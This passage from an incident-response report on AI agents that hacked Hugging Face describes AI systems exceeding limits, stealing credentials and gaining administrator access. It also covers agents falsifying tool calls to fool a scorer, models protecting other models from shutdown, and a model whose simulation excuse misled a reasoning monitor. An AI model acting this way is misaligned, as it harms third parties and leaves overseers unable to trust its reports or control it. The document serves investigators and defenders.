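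In February 2026, Palisade Research demonstrated shutdown resistance on a physical robot and found in simulated trials that explicit instructions reduced the behaviour but did not eliminate it. Fortune (2026) reported on a study from UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz that gave seven models a task that would lead to another model's shutdown. All seven acted to protect the other model, in ways that the researchers say included deception and disabling the shutdown.

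*The Law of Stop* points out that the dilemmas in such studies are artificial, that models often suspect a test, and that nobody has measured how often resistance occurs in real use. The experiments show that agents can resist, but provide little evidence of how often they would in an actual incident.

### Designing a stop that does not need the agent's cooperation

Even the best results are not good enough to rely on when thousands of runs are active. If a model complies in all of 1,000 trials, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, 30 out of 10,000 agents would not comply, and OpenAI had launched tens of thousands. The rate could be much higher in an incident, because agents may have conflicting instructions, as Gemini did in the versions with the worst results.

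Responders should therefore stop an agent by taking away things it needs, such as model access, computing power and its network connection. They can also send it a clear instruction to stop, which takes little effort and may prevent some damage, but the shutdown should work even if the agent ignores it. They should not treat the agent's report that it has stopped as evidence that it has. Given the findings from Berkeley and Santa Cruz, they should also check the result themselves if they use another AI agent to do the shutdown.

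The controls also have to be outside the agent's reach. By the time OpenAI began its shutdown, agents had administrator rights over a research cluster and had replaced parts of a test environment with versions they controlled. A stop command sent through those systems might have failed, or the systems might have wrongly reported that it had worked.

None of the published accounts of the July incident describes an agent trying to prevent or delay its own shutdown. Some agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to crash or end their runs, because the results would help the others. But outsiders have not checked the shutdown itself, since the period Wijk and colleagues examined ended on 13 July. The agents could also continue their work without protecting any particular run. The agent that started the main message board passed its notes to a newer agent with the same task and a much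 larger budget, and others backed up their notes on the board in case their containers reset.

METR's assessment of internal models at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026 is mildly reassuring. According to URIBurner's summary, *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, agents could plausibly have started small deployments outside their developers' control, but could not have made them highly robust against an active effort to shut them down. The assessment predates the July incident, and models have improved since.

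### The AI Kill Switch Act

U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would make the ability to shut down a model a legal requirement. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill, H.R. 9917, in the House of Representatives on 23 July. A supporter quoted by Lieu's office argues that no law currently guarantees that developers can stop their most powerful systems. In Ted Lieu's office's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), Lieu said on 6 August that continuing hacks by AI agents made the bill more urgent. It is still a proposal, and if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

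A bipartisan bill would require developers to maintain the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful models. Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* reports that the bill covers companies earning at least $500 million a year from such a model. The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown when a deployed model causes catastrophic harm, and a company that defied the order could face penalties of up to $20 million a day.

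According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the bill would also require developers to report certain events, including sabotage of a shutdown instruction, but only if they happen outside structured testing. The sponsors cite the July incident as a reason for the bill, yet OpenAI could argue that the bill would not have required it to report the attack. The agents were taking a structured test when they broke into Hugging Face, and the main model was never deployed to the public. A clearer rule would end the testing exemption as soon as an agent reaches a system outside the test.

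## Collecting the records and joining them into one timeline

Once the agent has stopped, responders have to work out what it did from records held by several organisations. In the July incident, OpenAI had the agents' transcripts, Hugging Face had its own server logs, and some of the evidence was on third-party services. TryHackMe, an online security training company, has built an exercise around the intrusion with six sources of evidence, and warns trainees that no single source covers the whole attack.

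### What each record can show

Most investigations draw on the records below. A proxy is a server that passes on web traffic, and a DNS log lists the site names a machine looked up before connecting.

| Record | What it can establish | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | The model's aims, its commands and the results it received | Scripts that kept running after the agent launched them |
| Harness log | When each tool call went out, for which run and to which container | Anything the agent did by another route |
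| Host sensor | Which programs started, which files they opened and which addresses they contacted | Machines without a sensor |
| Disk or memory image | Files, running programs, open connections and keys held in memory | Most of what happened before the copy |
| Proxy and DNS logs | Which outside sites a machine contacted, and when | The content of most encrypted traffic |
| Control-plane log | Administrative requests, with the identity, time and result | Commands inside a container and, often, reads of stored data |
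| Application log | Which records or files an account read or changed | Details the developers chose not to log |
| Outside service's log | Logins, uploads and downloads on that service | Entries the service has deleted or will not share |

A transcript is usually the best place to start because it has the agent's commands in order and the reasons for them. Responders should still confirm the important steps in other records, since agents can falsify tool calls. In TryHackMe's exercise, each entry in the agent's trace refers to matching entries in the other files, but in a real incident investigators have to find those matches themselves.

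Developers usually store transcripts centrally, but coding agents that people install on their own computers also leave session logs on those computers. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* (2026) reports prompt logs on machines that ran Claude Code, Codex, Cursor or Gemini. VPNCentral's *Hackers Used Claude and Codex Agents in Real-World Exploitation* adds that investigators may find the agent's workspace, the scripts it wrote and the files it downloaded.

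Researchers at the security firm OpenAnalysis used such logs to investigate a human attacker who was working through agents. *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* describes how a server belonging to a friend of the researchers became a base for attacks on other organisations. The friend copied the attacker's working directory before cleaning the server. Because the attacker had installed Claude Code and Codex there, the copy contained full session logs, including the attacker's prompts, the tools the agents used and the models' reasoning.

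The logs documented break-ins at 14 or more companies, according to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026). If the friend had cleaned the server first, that evidence would have been lost. For each successful breach, Claude had drafted a report estimating what the stolen data might be worth. Nothing in the logs confirmed that the attacker made money from the data, but a sale could easily have happened without the agents' involvement.

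SpecterOps' *Blacklight* (2026) notes that Codex and Claude Code keep files on the host that may contain access tokens and other credentials, and that a valid token may let its holder impersonate the user's agent session. Investigators should therefore encrypt their copies of these files, limit who can open them and treat every credential in them as exposed.

### What to copy first

Responders first collect whatever will disappear soonest. That is usually the memory of running machines and containers, then the files inside the containers, then any logs the system will soon overwrite. A disk can wait longer if nobody uses the machine. On the first day, responders should also ask outside services to preserve their logs, because responders cannot stop another company's routine deletion.

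Responders need a short-lived container's memory and files, as well as the scheduling record that links the container to a run, a machine and a software image. Without that record, they may have a complete copy of the container but not know which agent used it. Kubernetes, the most widely used software for managing clusters, keeps its event messages about containers starting, failing and stopping for only an hour by default.

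If a container no longer exists, other systems may still have traces of it. A package server may have logged its downloads, and a sensor on the host machine may have recorded the programs it ran. In July, container resets removed recent activity from some transcripts, but messages the agents had already posted stayed on the board. OpenAI copied the board's storage on 20 July.

Cloud logs often lack the records of data access that responders need. Amazon's CloudTrail logs administrative requests, such as creating an account, by default, but it logs reads of individual stored files only if the customer has turned that on. Google Cloud also leaves data-access logging off by default for most of its services.

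Responders should turn on the missing log in case somebody uses a stolen credential again, but it will not show what happened before it was turned on. They can partly fill that gap with network flow logs, which record how much data moved between two addresses but not what it was. If a bucket holds 40 gigabytes and only two megabytes left it, the agent did not copy the whole bucket, though it could still have copied a file of passwords. Hugging Face used flow logs this way to rule out bulk extraction from an internal database that agents had read, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

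### Putting the records on one clock

Before joining the records, responders convert every time to UTC and measure how far each clock is off. Suppose a proxy logs a request at 14:02:10, and the server that received it logs the same request at 14:05:10. The request took less than a second to arrive, so the server's clock is about three minutes ahead of the proxy's. Responders subtract three minutes from the server's times and keep the originals beside the corrected ones. They repeat the comparison for other days because clocks drift.

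Many logs record two times for each event, one for when it happened and one for when the logging system received it. Mixing them can make an effect appear to come before its cause. If a clock correction is only accurate to within 30 seconds, responders cannot tell from the clocks alone which of two events came first when they happened ten seconds apart on different machines. They can sometimes work out the order from the events themselves, because a server cannot answer a request before receiving it.

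Wijk and colleagues had transcripts with approximate start and end times for each run but no times for individual actions. OpenAI told them it could not feasibly reconstruct the missing timestamps with the time and computing power available. The investigators developed a way to estimate them and checked it against exact timestamps that OpenAI retrieved for 20 tool calls.

A common way to estimate missing times in a transcript is to find steps that another system also recorded. If a server logged the file written in step 400 at 14:00 and the file written in step 600 at 15:00, step 500 happened between those times. A guess of 14:30 is reasonable, but it could be far off if the agent spent most of the hour waiting for one command to finish.

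Wijk and colleagues consider their method reasonably well validated, and it is probably good enough for their charts of activity per hour. But even if all 20 checked estimates had been close, and OpenAI had picked the tool calls at random, up to about one in seven of the other estimates could be badly wrong (at 95% confidence). If investigators want to know whether an agent used a stolen key before or after another agent posted it, an error of a few minutes could reverse the answer.

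### Matching the records

Responders then look for identifiers that appear in more than one record, such as a run, container, request or credential ID. A network address can also link two entries if the times agree, but cloud providers reuse addresses, so an address alone is weak evidence.

Some identifiers change too often to be useful for matching records. ZenML's *Forensic Analysis of an Autonomous AI Agent Security Breach* (2026) explains that each new outside sandbox the agents used had a random hostname, so matching records by hostname would have shown many unrelated machines. Accounts and storage locations last longer. In *Further public evidence of the OpenAI HuggingFace attack*, outside researchers connected two accounts because scripts associated with one sent their results to storage that belonged to the other. When the researchers found keys that the agents had taken, they stopped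 and contacted Hugging Face.

Software can identify a file by a fingerprint computed from its contents. On 12 July, agents downloaded the same 731-megabyte private file twice, once from an outside sandbox and once through Artifactory. Identical fingerprints would link those copies even if the agents had renamed them, but this works only for exact copies. OpenAI says an agent encrypted another private archive and uploaded it in five parts, none of which would have the original's fingerprint.

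The identifier investigators search for also affects how many runs they find. OpenAI first gave Wijk and colleagues about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. When it later searched for the name of the main message board, it found 1,196. The first search could find only runs with signs that people already knew to look for.

Responders may also have to combine many entries into one event. OpenAI's copy of the board's storage contained about 20 million files and directories. About 1.2 million had the prefix agents used for communication, and most of these were fragments of files. After reassembling the fragments, Wijk and colleagues had about 6,000 files and 63,000 other messages.

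### Tracing causes and effects

After matching the records, responders can draw the events as a graph. Its points are processes (running programs), identities, files and hosts. Each event is a timestamped arrow pointing in the direction that data or control moved. When a process reads a file, for example, the arrow goes from the file to the process.

Responders find the cause of a suspicious event by tracing back through the events that led to it. On 19 July, agents regained administrator access to Artifactory with a token they had made. The trace runs from the token to the signing key, then to files in Artifactory's cache, and then to the earlier agents that had left the files there. Agents had obtained a signing key for Artifactory by 13 July, so a search limited to the day of the alert would probably have missed the earliest events.

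Responders find the effects by following the arrows forwards through later events. Suppose a program writes file A at 10:00, reads a file planted by an agent at 10:05 and writes file B at 10:10. A forward trace from the planted file marks B but not A. If the recorded time for A were more than five minutes late, the trace would mark A as well.

The trace marks B even if the planted file had no influence on it, because the records show only that the program read one file and later wrote another. This can make a forward trace far too broad. A program that runs for weeks may write thousands of files after reading a planted one, and the trace will mark them all. It will then mark everything that other programs write after reading those files, until it covers most of the network. Researchers call this problem dependency explosion.

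Shared services make the problem worse. A trace from the compromise of Artifactory would mark every container that later installed a package from it. Similarly, an agent that read the message board once might have picked up a stolen key or nothing useful, but the trace connects that agent to everything it could have read there.

Responders can narrow the trace by dividing a program's activity into separate requests, or by checking what passed between two systems. For instance, agents replaced a trusted container image in Artifactory's cache with their own. Any workload that requested the trusted image afterwards could have received the replacement. OpenAI confirmed the substitution but found no evidence that any workload had fetched or run the agents' image. Responders can use that finding to rule out the workloads only if the download records are complete.

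### Attempted, reached, read or changed

A long timeline can make an incident look worse than it was, since a refused request and a stolen file each take up one line. It helps to sort the events by their outcome:

- *Attempted*: the system refused the action, or the action failed.
- *Reached*: the agent gained working access to a system or account, but there is no evidence that it took or altered anything there.
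- *Read*: the agent received data.
- *Changed*: the agent altered something.

The four events below come from OpenAI's technical report. The third column lists the kind of record that would normally settle the question, which may not be the kind OpenAI or Hugging Face used.

| Event in July | Outcome | Record that would settle it | What responders check next |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent asked a Hugging Face cluster for its stored secrets and the cluster refused | Attempted | Control-plane log showing the refusal | Whether another identity got the secrets |
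| An agent confirmed that leaked credentials gave it write access to Hugging Face accounts | Reached | Hugging Face's login and request logs | What anyone did with those accounts afterwards |
| An agent read ten protected rows of a dataset | Read | Application log showing the rows returned | Whether the rows contained personal data or credentials |
| Agents altered a private code repository and proposed merging the change | Changed | The repository's audit log | What the change did and whether anything ran because of it |

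Other agents obtained production secrets from Hugging Face's clusters, so the refusal in the first row does not mean that the secrets were safe. Responders should check every route to the same data before deciding whether it was exposed.

In the last row, the proposal triggered an automated job that sent a signal over the network. This event also shows why an audit log is better evidence than the repository's current contents. According to noze, Hugging Face found no unauthorised changes or branches (separate working copies of the code) in its review. OpenAI later reported that agents had altered a repository on a branch that was then deleted. Both accounts could be right if Hugging Face checked only what remained.

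Dry runs are easy to put in the wrong group. Carreira told Fortune that the agents made every destructive cloud request as a dry run, meaning the provider simulated the action without carrying it out. Anyone reading only the names of the requests would conclude that the agents had deleted things. These requests belong under "attempted". But a successful dry run can confirm that an agent had permission to do the damage, and in that case the target belongs in the potential blast radius.

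### How Hugging Face reconstructed the intrusion

Hugging Face's account of 27 July covers 02:28 on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July. Its interactive replay of the timeline gives a total of 17,613 recovered actions in about 6,280 clusters.

Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from the outside sandbox while it was stopping the intrusion. In the summary that Schneier quotes, it says it matched those logs to commands and test submissions, then compared them with its own records from its API and the machines and containers that process datasets. According to noze's daily figures, 4,914 of the actions took place on 9 and 10 July, before the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems. Without the sandbox logs, Hugging Face would not have been able to see most of those actions.

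Many of the records were unreadable at first because the agents had encoded what they sent. According to noze, a plain search found only a quarter of the secrets that Hugging Face recovered after decoding the logs. A list of stolen credentials based on the plain search would have left out most of those secrets.

The decoding was too much work to do by hand, and the commercial models that Hugging Face tried first refused to help. ZenML identifies them as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own hardware. The model decoded most of the material and helped to build a tool for browsing the actions. Hugging Face points out that running it in-house also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company.

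The METR and Redwood investigators ran into similar restrictions when they used GPT-5.6 Sol, until OpenAI gave them a version without the cybersecurity filters. OpenAI also raised their limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) per minute, and the investigators estimate that they used about $400,000 of free credits in six days. A small company would struggle to analyse an incident of this size so quickly, even using a model without such restrictions.

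SANS Internet Storm Center advises responders not to assume that their tools will work on material from a real attack. Testing a model on such material before an incident is a sensible precaution. *Be Ready Before the Attack* (Boudier, 2026), a guide published on Hugging Face four days after the company's disclosure, recommends having an open model ready to run in-house.

The total of 17,613 actions is a poor measure of the damage. Hugging Face told Fortune that most of the actions failed, and the total includes activity outside the company and only the actions Hugging Face could recover. Dubach reports that Hugging Face had to correct its wording on how long the intrusion lasted. The recovered activity spans about four and a half days, but the agents were inside Hugging Face's infrastructure only from 11 July.

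Hugging Face also could not easily tell how many agents were responsible. Its summary refers throughout to "the agent", but OpenAI's transcripts showed that about 700 took part. Commands from many runs had passed through the same outside sandbox, and a victim may be unable to separate them without the operator's records.

### Evidence on public sites

HiddenLayer, a security company, found some of the evidence in public repositories where the agents had stored tools and stolen data. It based its own analysis on more than 500 files from those repositories.

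Outside researchers made a much larger find in September. Staff at Parse, a startup, began investigating when they learned that agents had tried to use a Parse product in June. They found fragments of code on a public link-shortening service, each containing the address of the next. With other researchers, they eventually reassembled more than 80,000 scripts and other payloads. They removed credentials and personal information, then published the results on 25 September in Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*.

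Hugging Face confirmed that the payloads matched material from its own investigation and that it had revoked the credentials in July. It knew that the agents had used link shorteners, but it did not know about this list of links, which had been public for more than two months. Its reconstruction largely matched what the agents had sent, but it had missed some of the places where copies remained. Revoking the credentials made those copies much less dangerous, but it could not protect any private data in them. Once responders have recovered a stolen file or script, they should search for other copies, including on services that do not appear in their own logs.

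## Checking that the record is true and complete

Responders who have built a timeline must still check that its entries are true and that nothing is missing. In the July incident, some of the agents' transcripts contained false entries, and the first set that OpenAI gave to outside investigators left out most of the attack.

### Falsified tool calls

At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined contain falsified tool calls, where the transcript shows a command or result that differs from what happened. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST". Every falsified call the investigators found was a small test like this one and was easy to spot.

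The agents were trying to fool the test's automated scorer. After reading the ExploitGym paper, they believed the scorer would check their transcripts for whether they had solved the task as intended. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. At least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, and earlier estimates with looser criteria were around 50%. The investigators found very little reasoning by the agents about hiding from people. That is mildly reassuring about the agents' aims, but a false entry meant for a scorer can also mislead a human investigator.

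The true number of affected transcripts is probably higher than 96. An AI classifier produced the count, and it missed several cases that the investigators know of, including one by the agent that started the main message board. An earlier search for deception in general had missed the falsified calls. The investigators noticed them while following up that search, on their third visit to OpenAI, and only then searched specifically for tampering. Responders should run that specific search from the start.

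Larger falsifications could have escaped notice. Wijk and colleagues looked for subtler cases, and for agents that had falsified many calls to achieve something, and found neither. They accept that a sufficiently good falsification might be invisible in the transcript. But they argue that these small tests are far from undetectable tampering, so they would expect to see cases in between. This seems right, especially since the agents shared their methods on the message board. The investigators saw no messages there about succeeding at more ambitious falsification, although they did not search thoroughly.

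Agents also edited log files inside their own containers, but this did not affect the transcripts, which OpenAI recorded separately. The investigators found no case of an agent changing an earlier entry in a real transcript on or before 13 July. They cannot rule it out for the following days, when agents broke further into OpenAI's systems.

A falsified tool call is harder to guard against than an edited log, because the result is already false when the system records it. Tamper-evident storage can show that nobody has altered the log, but not that its entries are true.

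OpenAI's researchers told Wijk and colleagues that monitoring designed to detect severe deception had found nothing notable in the transcripts scanned so far, though that work was unfinished. This is consistent with the outside assessment, but the two accounts are not independent, because both rest on transcripts that OpenAI recorded and OpenAI says the outside assessment informed its own analysis.

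Responders can limit the damage from false entries because the agents' preparations were visible in their transcripts. Once an agent has made those preparations, responders should treat all later results from that run as unconfirmed until another record supports them. They can also look for effects that the recorded actions should have left outside the transcript. When an agent tested a falsified call, the command in its transcript should have created a file, but no file appeared. A real login should appear in the server's log, and a real download in the network records.

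For scoping, it is even more important to check that every connection recorded by the machine's sensors has a matching tool call in the transcript. A connection without one may mean that the agent did something its transcript does not show. A script left running in the background could also explain the connection, so responders need to look for one before concluding that the agent falsified anything.

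### Checking messages and times

The names on the message board could be wrong, because agents could post under any name. On 13 July, one agent reported that it had accidentally impersonated another, and agents then began to sign some messages cryptographically. By the end of the day, at least 19 agents had published keys and sent 429 signed messages, a tiny share of the board's traffic. To verify the author of any other message, the investigators had to find the transcript of the agent that wrote it. Once they had the larger set of transcripts, they could do this for almost any message, and the names usually turned out to be correct.

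A message can be wrong even when its author is known. For example, agents confidently predicted when containers would reset, and other agents soon found that the predictions were false. If an agent reports that a stolen key works, responders should check the key's use before concluding that the agent gained access.

Agents may also have removed messages before OpenAI copied the board on 20 July. They had administrator access to the cluster running Artifactory by 19 July, which would have made this fairly easy. Wijk and colleagues saw agents try to edit or delete messages earlier in the month but never saw an attempt succeed. They think it unlikely that deletions materially changed the copy, but they had no transcripts from 19 July to check.

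The investigators tested the estimated times in the transcripts on a larger sample than the 20 tool calls that OpenAI checked. In about 139,000 cases, they hid a known time and estimated it from the known times around it. Half the estimates were within about 12 seconds of the known time and 99.8% were within five minutes, but the worst was about nine hours off. Known times tend to occur close together, so the test mostly covered the parts of the transcripts where estimating was easy. If the order of two events matters, responders should check how far each is from a known time instead of relying on the average error.

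### Why stated reasoning is weak evidence of intent

An agent's recorded reasoning can accurately show what the model wrote but poorly explain what it did. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026), its Claude models attacked real organisations during tests because they believed the systems were part of a simulation. The models had been told in their prompts that there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. Anthropic concluded that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure.

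In September, Anthropic revised this explanation. It said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said they were. It now thinks that the models interpreted evidence selectively to justify continuing, and that they were reckless about causing harm.

The clearest evidence comes from Claude Mythos 5, which published a malicious software package while repeatedly stating that it was in a simulation. Anthropic's researchers restarted the model from various points in the transcript and edited the evidence it saw. If the stated belief explained the attack, clearer signs that the internet was real should have made the model hold back. Those signs made it more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but they did not meaningfully change its actions until the evidence was unambiguous, when it stood down.

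The researchers also showed separate instances of Mythos 5 the results of individual tool calls without the preceding context. These instances were much more likely to recognise that a system was real than the model had been during the incident. The model was also more likely to admit possible harm when the researchers said no outside observer would see its answer.

The experiments show that Mythos 5's stated belief about its environment was a poor guide to what it would do when that belief became harder to hold. This doesn't prove that the model secretly knew the truth. Anthropic's analysis of its internal activity only weakly suggested that its statements were more confident than its internal state. The model also stopped when the evidence left no doubt, so its beliefs about the environment probably had some influence on its actions.

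Claude Opus 4.7's stated reasoning was a better guide to its behaviour. It recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead significantly less often.

The third model, an internal research model, stopped its attack when it realised that its target was real. Anthropic counted this as a hopeful sign in July, but when researchers later restarted the run from earlier points, the model continued the attack in most attempts. The model did decide to stop in the original run, but one transcript could not show how often it would do so.

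Responders can reasonably give more weight to an agent's admissions than to its excuses. Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face wrote that the attack was outside their task, which is fairly strong evidence that they recognised a limit. A claim that the target is only simulated deserves more suspicion, because it gives the agent a justification for continuing.

Such an excuse can also mislead automated monitors. Anthropic found that its new monitors for reviewing models' reasoning after a run would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. The new monitors caught the other incidents they were tested on, and separate monitors that can block actions as they happen reliably caught this kind of behaviour. It makes sense for at least one monitor to judge the actions without seeing the model's reasons for them.

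### Errors by AI analysts

Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the analysis for Wijk and colleagues and produced well over a thousand pages of reports. One left out a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators also asked an agent to search for anything interesting, and many of its claims did not hold up when they checked them.

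The AI analysts also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, with a description that made the change look harmless. The analyst's write-up did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second opinion from another copy of the same model made the analysis worse by suggesting that the first analyst might have overstated the problem, partly because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

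Some of the results most relevant to scoping received little human attention. The investigators ran 12 searches across the full set of transcripts, including one for other organisations that agents had attacked on the way to Hugging Face. They read its results quickly and saw no major targets besides OpenAI. This is weak evidence that there were no others, particularly as OpenAI had already reported that agents had entered accounts on four other services. They did not have time to read much of the analysis from three of the other searches.

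The AI analysts also reported things that had not happened. A search for agents that considered alerting a person to the hacking returned ten results, of which only three to six were genuine. False results like these waste time, but people can find them by reading what the search returned. Omissions are more dangerous in scoping because nobody reads the material that the AI has dismissed.

Sol had also taken part in the attack, but ordinary mistakes are better documented than deliberate deception. The investigators think a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of the mistakes.

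A sensible compromise is to let AI do the first search and have people read a random sample of what it rejected. For the most important questions, responders could repeat the search with a model from another developer, which is less likely to miss the same things. They can also test an AI analyst by adding known examples of harmful activity to the material and counting how many it finds. If it finds all 60 examples, it probably misses fewer than 5% of cases like them, but it could still miss many cases of kinds the examples didn't cover.

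### How Anthropic's first search missed an incident

Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident. The review covered 141,006 runs in which Anthropic thought Claude could have reached the internet, and the company had identified three incidents by the next day. The search relied on AI agents and missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access.

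Staff discovered the missing set in August while preparing material for METR. It contained a fourth incident, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which brought the total number of runs involved from six to seven. The incident happened in January, whereas Anthropic had thought the earliest was in April. Reading the 141,006 runs more carefully would not have uncovered the fourth incident, because it was in none of them.

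Anthropic then ran a much wider search of about 481 million transcripts, which included many tests unrelated to cybersecurity, training environments and the logs of subagents. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 1.9% of the total, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity, though it may have found less serious ones.

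The proportion of harmful runs that a search finds is called its recall. In a search with two stages, the overall recall is a product:

**R = r₁ × r₂**

Here r₁ is the share of harmful runs that the first stage flags, and r₂ is the share of those flagged runs that the second stage recognises. The second stage cannot recover anything that the first has discarded. The formula also assumes that every harmful run is among the transcripts searched. If only a share *c* of them is, the result becomes:

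**R = c × r₁ × r₂**

Suppose the transcripts include 90% of the harmful runs, the initial scan flags 95% of those, and the reviewer recognises 90% of what it receives. The search then finds only 77% of the harmful runs, although each rate is high. The known failure in Anthropic's first search was that the transcripts didn't include all the harmful runs. Searching 481 million transcripts should have raised the share included considerably, but it doesn't show whether Claude would recognise a harmful run when reviewing one.

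Finding the four known incidents again is only weak evidence that the larger search worked. Even a search that misses half of all incidents would find all four about 6% of the time. The known incidents may also be easier to find than the unknown ones, since earlier searches found them. Adding invented incidents of different kinds to the data being searched would be a better test, and the company could add as many as it needed.

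### How much activity the July transcripts captured

Wijk and colleagues could test their transcripts against a separate record, the copy of the message board. They picked messages at random and tried to find the agent that had written each one. If that agent's transcript was missing, their set of transcripts was incomplete.

OpenAI had chosen the transcripts by looking for signs of the intrusion, but the investigators' first test showed that the set was very incomplete. Of 100 messages, 15 concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could trace only three of those 15 to the roughly 285 transcripts they then had. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and traced six. It then took a random sample of 2,000 messages, narrowed it to about 300 that were clearly about the attack, and traced 25% of them. Allowing for matches that the search had missed, OpenAI estimated that the transcripts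 accounted for roughly 30% of the messages about the attack.

After OpenAI supplied the larger set, the investigators sampled another 100 messages from 7 to 13 July, excluding file fragments. An AI analyst searched all the transcripts for the action that wrote each message.

| Result | Messages |
|---|---|
| Found the agent and the action that wrote the message | 93 |
| Found the likely agent, but its transcript ended before the message | 3 |
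| Found the agent, but a container reset had erased the action | 2 |
| Found the likely agent, but could not explain why the action was missing | 1 |
| Found an agent that had probably written a script that sent the message, but not when the script sent it | 1 |
| Found no agent | 1 |

The rows add up to 101, although there were only 100 messages. The four middle rows total seven, but the investigators write that there were six, so they may have counted one message twice. The difference is too small to affect their conclusions. They estimate that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity, and that the transcripts contain a bit over 90% of it.

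The statistical rule of three shows how much a sample like this can prove. If a share *p* of messages has no author in the set, the chance of finding an author for all *n* sampled messages is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*. If investigators found an author in the set for all 100 sampled messages, they could therefore be 95% confident that at most about 3% of all messages had no author in the set.

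The investigators had one miss, which raises the limit to about 4.7%. Their claim about the agents is therefore reasonable, but "well over 95%" is a best estimate, and the sample alone only just supports 95%. For the activity, the best estimate is 93%, and the true figure could be as low as about 87%. A separate calculation suggested that container resets erased 3–4% of the agents' activity after they found the board, which is consistent with the two messages lost that way.

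The test covers only messages on the main board. OpenAI estimates that this board held at least 95% of the agents' unauthorised communication through Artifactory. If the transcripts contain 93% of the board's messages and none from elsewhere, they could contain as little as about 88% of that communication. Agents also exchanged files through outside services, and an agent that attacked Hugging Face without posting anything could not have appeared in the sample. These gaps are probably small compared with the original gap, but a single unrecorded action can expose a credential.

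### Why random sampling fails for rare events

A random sample can show how complete a record is, but it can easily miss a handful of harmful runs. Suppose responders read 300 randomly chosen runs and find nothing wrong. By the rule of three, up to 1% of all runs could still be harmful, which is about 1,400 runs in a collection the size of Anthropic's first search.

Anthropic's four incidents involved seven runs. If responders read a share *f* of all the runs, chosen at random, the chance of missing all seven is approximately (1 − *f*)⁷. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, they need:

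**f = 1 − 0.05^(1/7) ≈ 0.35**

Reviewers would have to read about 35% of the runs to find a single harmful one, or about 49,000 in a collection of 141,000. Reading 1,000 would give them only about a 5% chance of finding one.

Finding every incident is much harder. Three of the four consisted of a single run each, so responders would have to read about 98% of the collection to have a 95% chance of seeing all four, and they might as well read all of it.

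A search for rare events has to look for particular signs, even though responders may choose the wrong ones. They can still check the search with random samples, especially if they sample more heavily from the runs it rejected that had network access or powerful credentials. If those samples are clean, the search probably did not overlook any common kind of harm, though it could still have missed a few individual runs.

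### Estimating what two searches have missed

Biologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching some animals, marking and releasing them, and seeing how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. Responders can use the same method, called capture-recapture, when two searches look for the same kind of harmful run:

**N = n₁ × n₂ / m**

Two searches give an estimate of the total number of harmful runs, *N* = *n₁* × *n₂* / *m*, where *n₁* and *n₂* are the numbers that each search found and *m* is the number that both found. Suppose one search found 40 harmful runs and another found 30, with 24 in common. The estimated total is 40 × 30 / 24 = 50. Together the searches found 46 different runs, so about four are probably still missing.

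The estimate depends on the searches being independent, meaning that a run found by the first search is no more likely than any other run to be found by the second, and this is often false. Two searches for the same stolen key, for example, will find many of the same runs and both miss a run that used a different key, so the formula will make the list look more complete than it is. The same thing happens if some runs are much more obvious than others.

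The result can be misleading, as Anthropic's two searches show. The first found three incidents, and the larger one found those three and one more. The formula gives 3 × 4 / 3 = 4, which would mean that the searches missed no incidents. But both searches relied on AI agents, and the company already knew about all four incidents when it ran the larger search. The numbers are also far too small for a useful estimate.

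The formula can go wrong in the other direction when the searches look for different things. OpenAI's two selections contained about 285 and 1,196 transcripts. Together they held about 1,300 different transcripts, so roughly 180 were in both. The formula would put the total at about 1,900, but OpenAI used different criteria for each selection, so the result doesn't estimate the size of any single group. The result is also very sensitive to rounding. If the two selections together held 1,325 transcripts instead of 1,300, it would rise by about 300.

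Responders should make the two searches as different as they can while looking for the same kind of event. One team could search the transcripts for unauthorised access, while another starts from network records and the affected organisation's logs. Even if the numbers are too small for the formula, every run that only one team finds will help explain what the other missed.

### The dispute over outside investigators' access

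OpenAI decided which period Wijk and colleagues could investigate. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the dates as 7 to 13 July. The investigators say the period formally began on 26 June, but this made little practical difference because they saw only one transcript from before 6 July, when OpenAI replaced its Artifactory server. They relied on OpenAI's assurance that they were not missing any critical steps between those dates.

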